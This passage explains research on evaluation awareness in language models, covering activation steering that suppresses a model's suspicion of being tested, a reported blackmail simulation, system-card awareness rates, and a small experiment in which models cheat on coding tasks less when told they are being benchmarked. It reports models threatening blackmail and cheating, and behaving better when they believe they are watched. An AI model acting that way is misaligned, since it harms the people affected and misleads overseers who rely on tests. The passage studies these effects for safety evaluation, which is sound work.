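If a model behaves worse after researchers suppress its suspicion of being tested, they may have removed its reason for behaving well, or they may have made it more harmful directly. The second explanation is a serious possibility because researchers derive the "test" direction in the model's activations from examples that also differ in other ways. Safety tests contain more dangerous requests than ordinary conversations, and invented scenarios read differently from real ones.

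*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested nine ways of constructing a steering direction on Kimi-K2.5, the open model that voiced the most suspicion in its survey. Of the four that Anthropic had used on Claude, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked on Kimi, and it changed harmfulness along with suspicion. A new direction separated the two better. It moved suspicion both ways but reduced harm at every strength, so in this experiment the change in harm cannot simply have followed the change in suspicion.

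NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in the simulation with the engineer. Its hidden states contained concepts such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off these and related patterns, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. The patterns resemble the contrast between fiction and reality that changed Kimi's harmfulness, so the same objection applies. Steering along an emotion vector also changed how often a Claude model resorted to blackmail, so the behaviour can change for reasons other than suspicion.

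The objection is weaker for type hints, since adding them harms nobody, but style could still be involved, because a push toward ordinary use might favour casual, simple code. Neither problem applies to the sign §, which is harmless and not part of any coding style. Steering along the type-hint direction changed how often § appeared on HarmBench by a factor of about 200, so that direction must affect something the model connects with evaluations, though it may affect other things as well.

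Further experiments could separate the explanations in the blackmail case. Researchers could suppress the same patterns after telling the model plainly that it is in a simulation, or in ordinary tasks where its hidden states show no sign of suspicion. If harmful behaviour increased just as much in the tasks without suspicion, the intervention would be making the model more harmful in some other way. Researchers could also steer the model along a direction for harmfulness, disturbing it by the same amount, and compare the effects.

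### Measurements in late 2026

Donnelly and colleagues note that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports how often the model voices suspicion of being tested. That rate is only a lower limit on how often it suspects a test. Anthropic now also includes hidden states in its measurements. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives an evaluation awareness rate of 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

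These rates are not comparable with the 16% and 26% for Opus 4.6. An investigating model with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, which means that the hidden states connect the suspicion to a concrete choice. A transcript can score this high even if the model voices its suspicion. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models.

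The judge infers the connection from readouts, and a readout can match a choice without causing it. So although the 43% appears to measure the suspicion's influence as well as its presence, it does not show that the suspicion caused the choices. In the post, cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour in real use.

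*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding an opening line that called it a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The author calls these results tentative, and they concern one environment and a test that the prompt announced. They show that the newer model behaves differently when told it is being tested. If suspecting a test without being told has a similar effect, audits that the model treats as tests will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.
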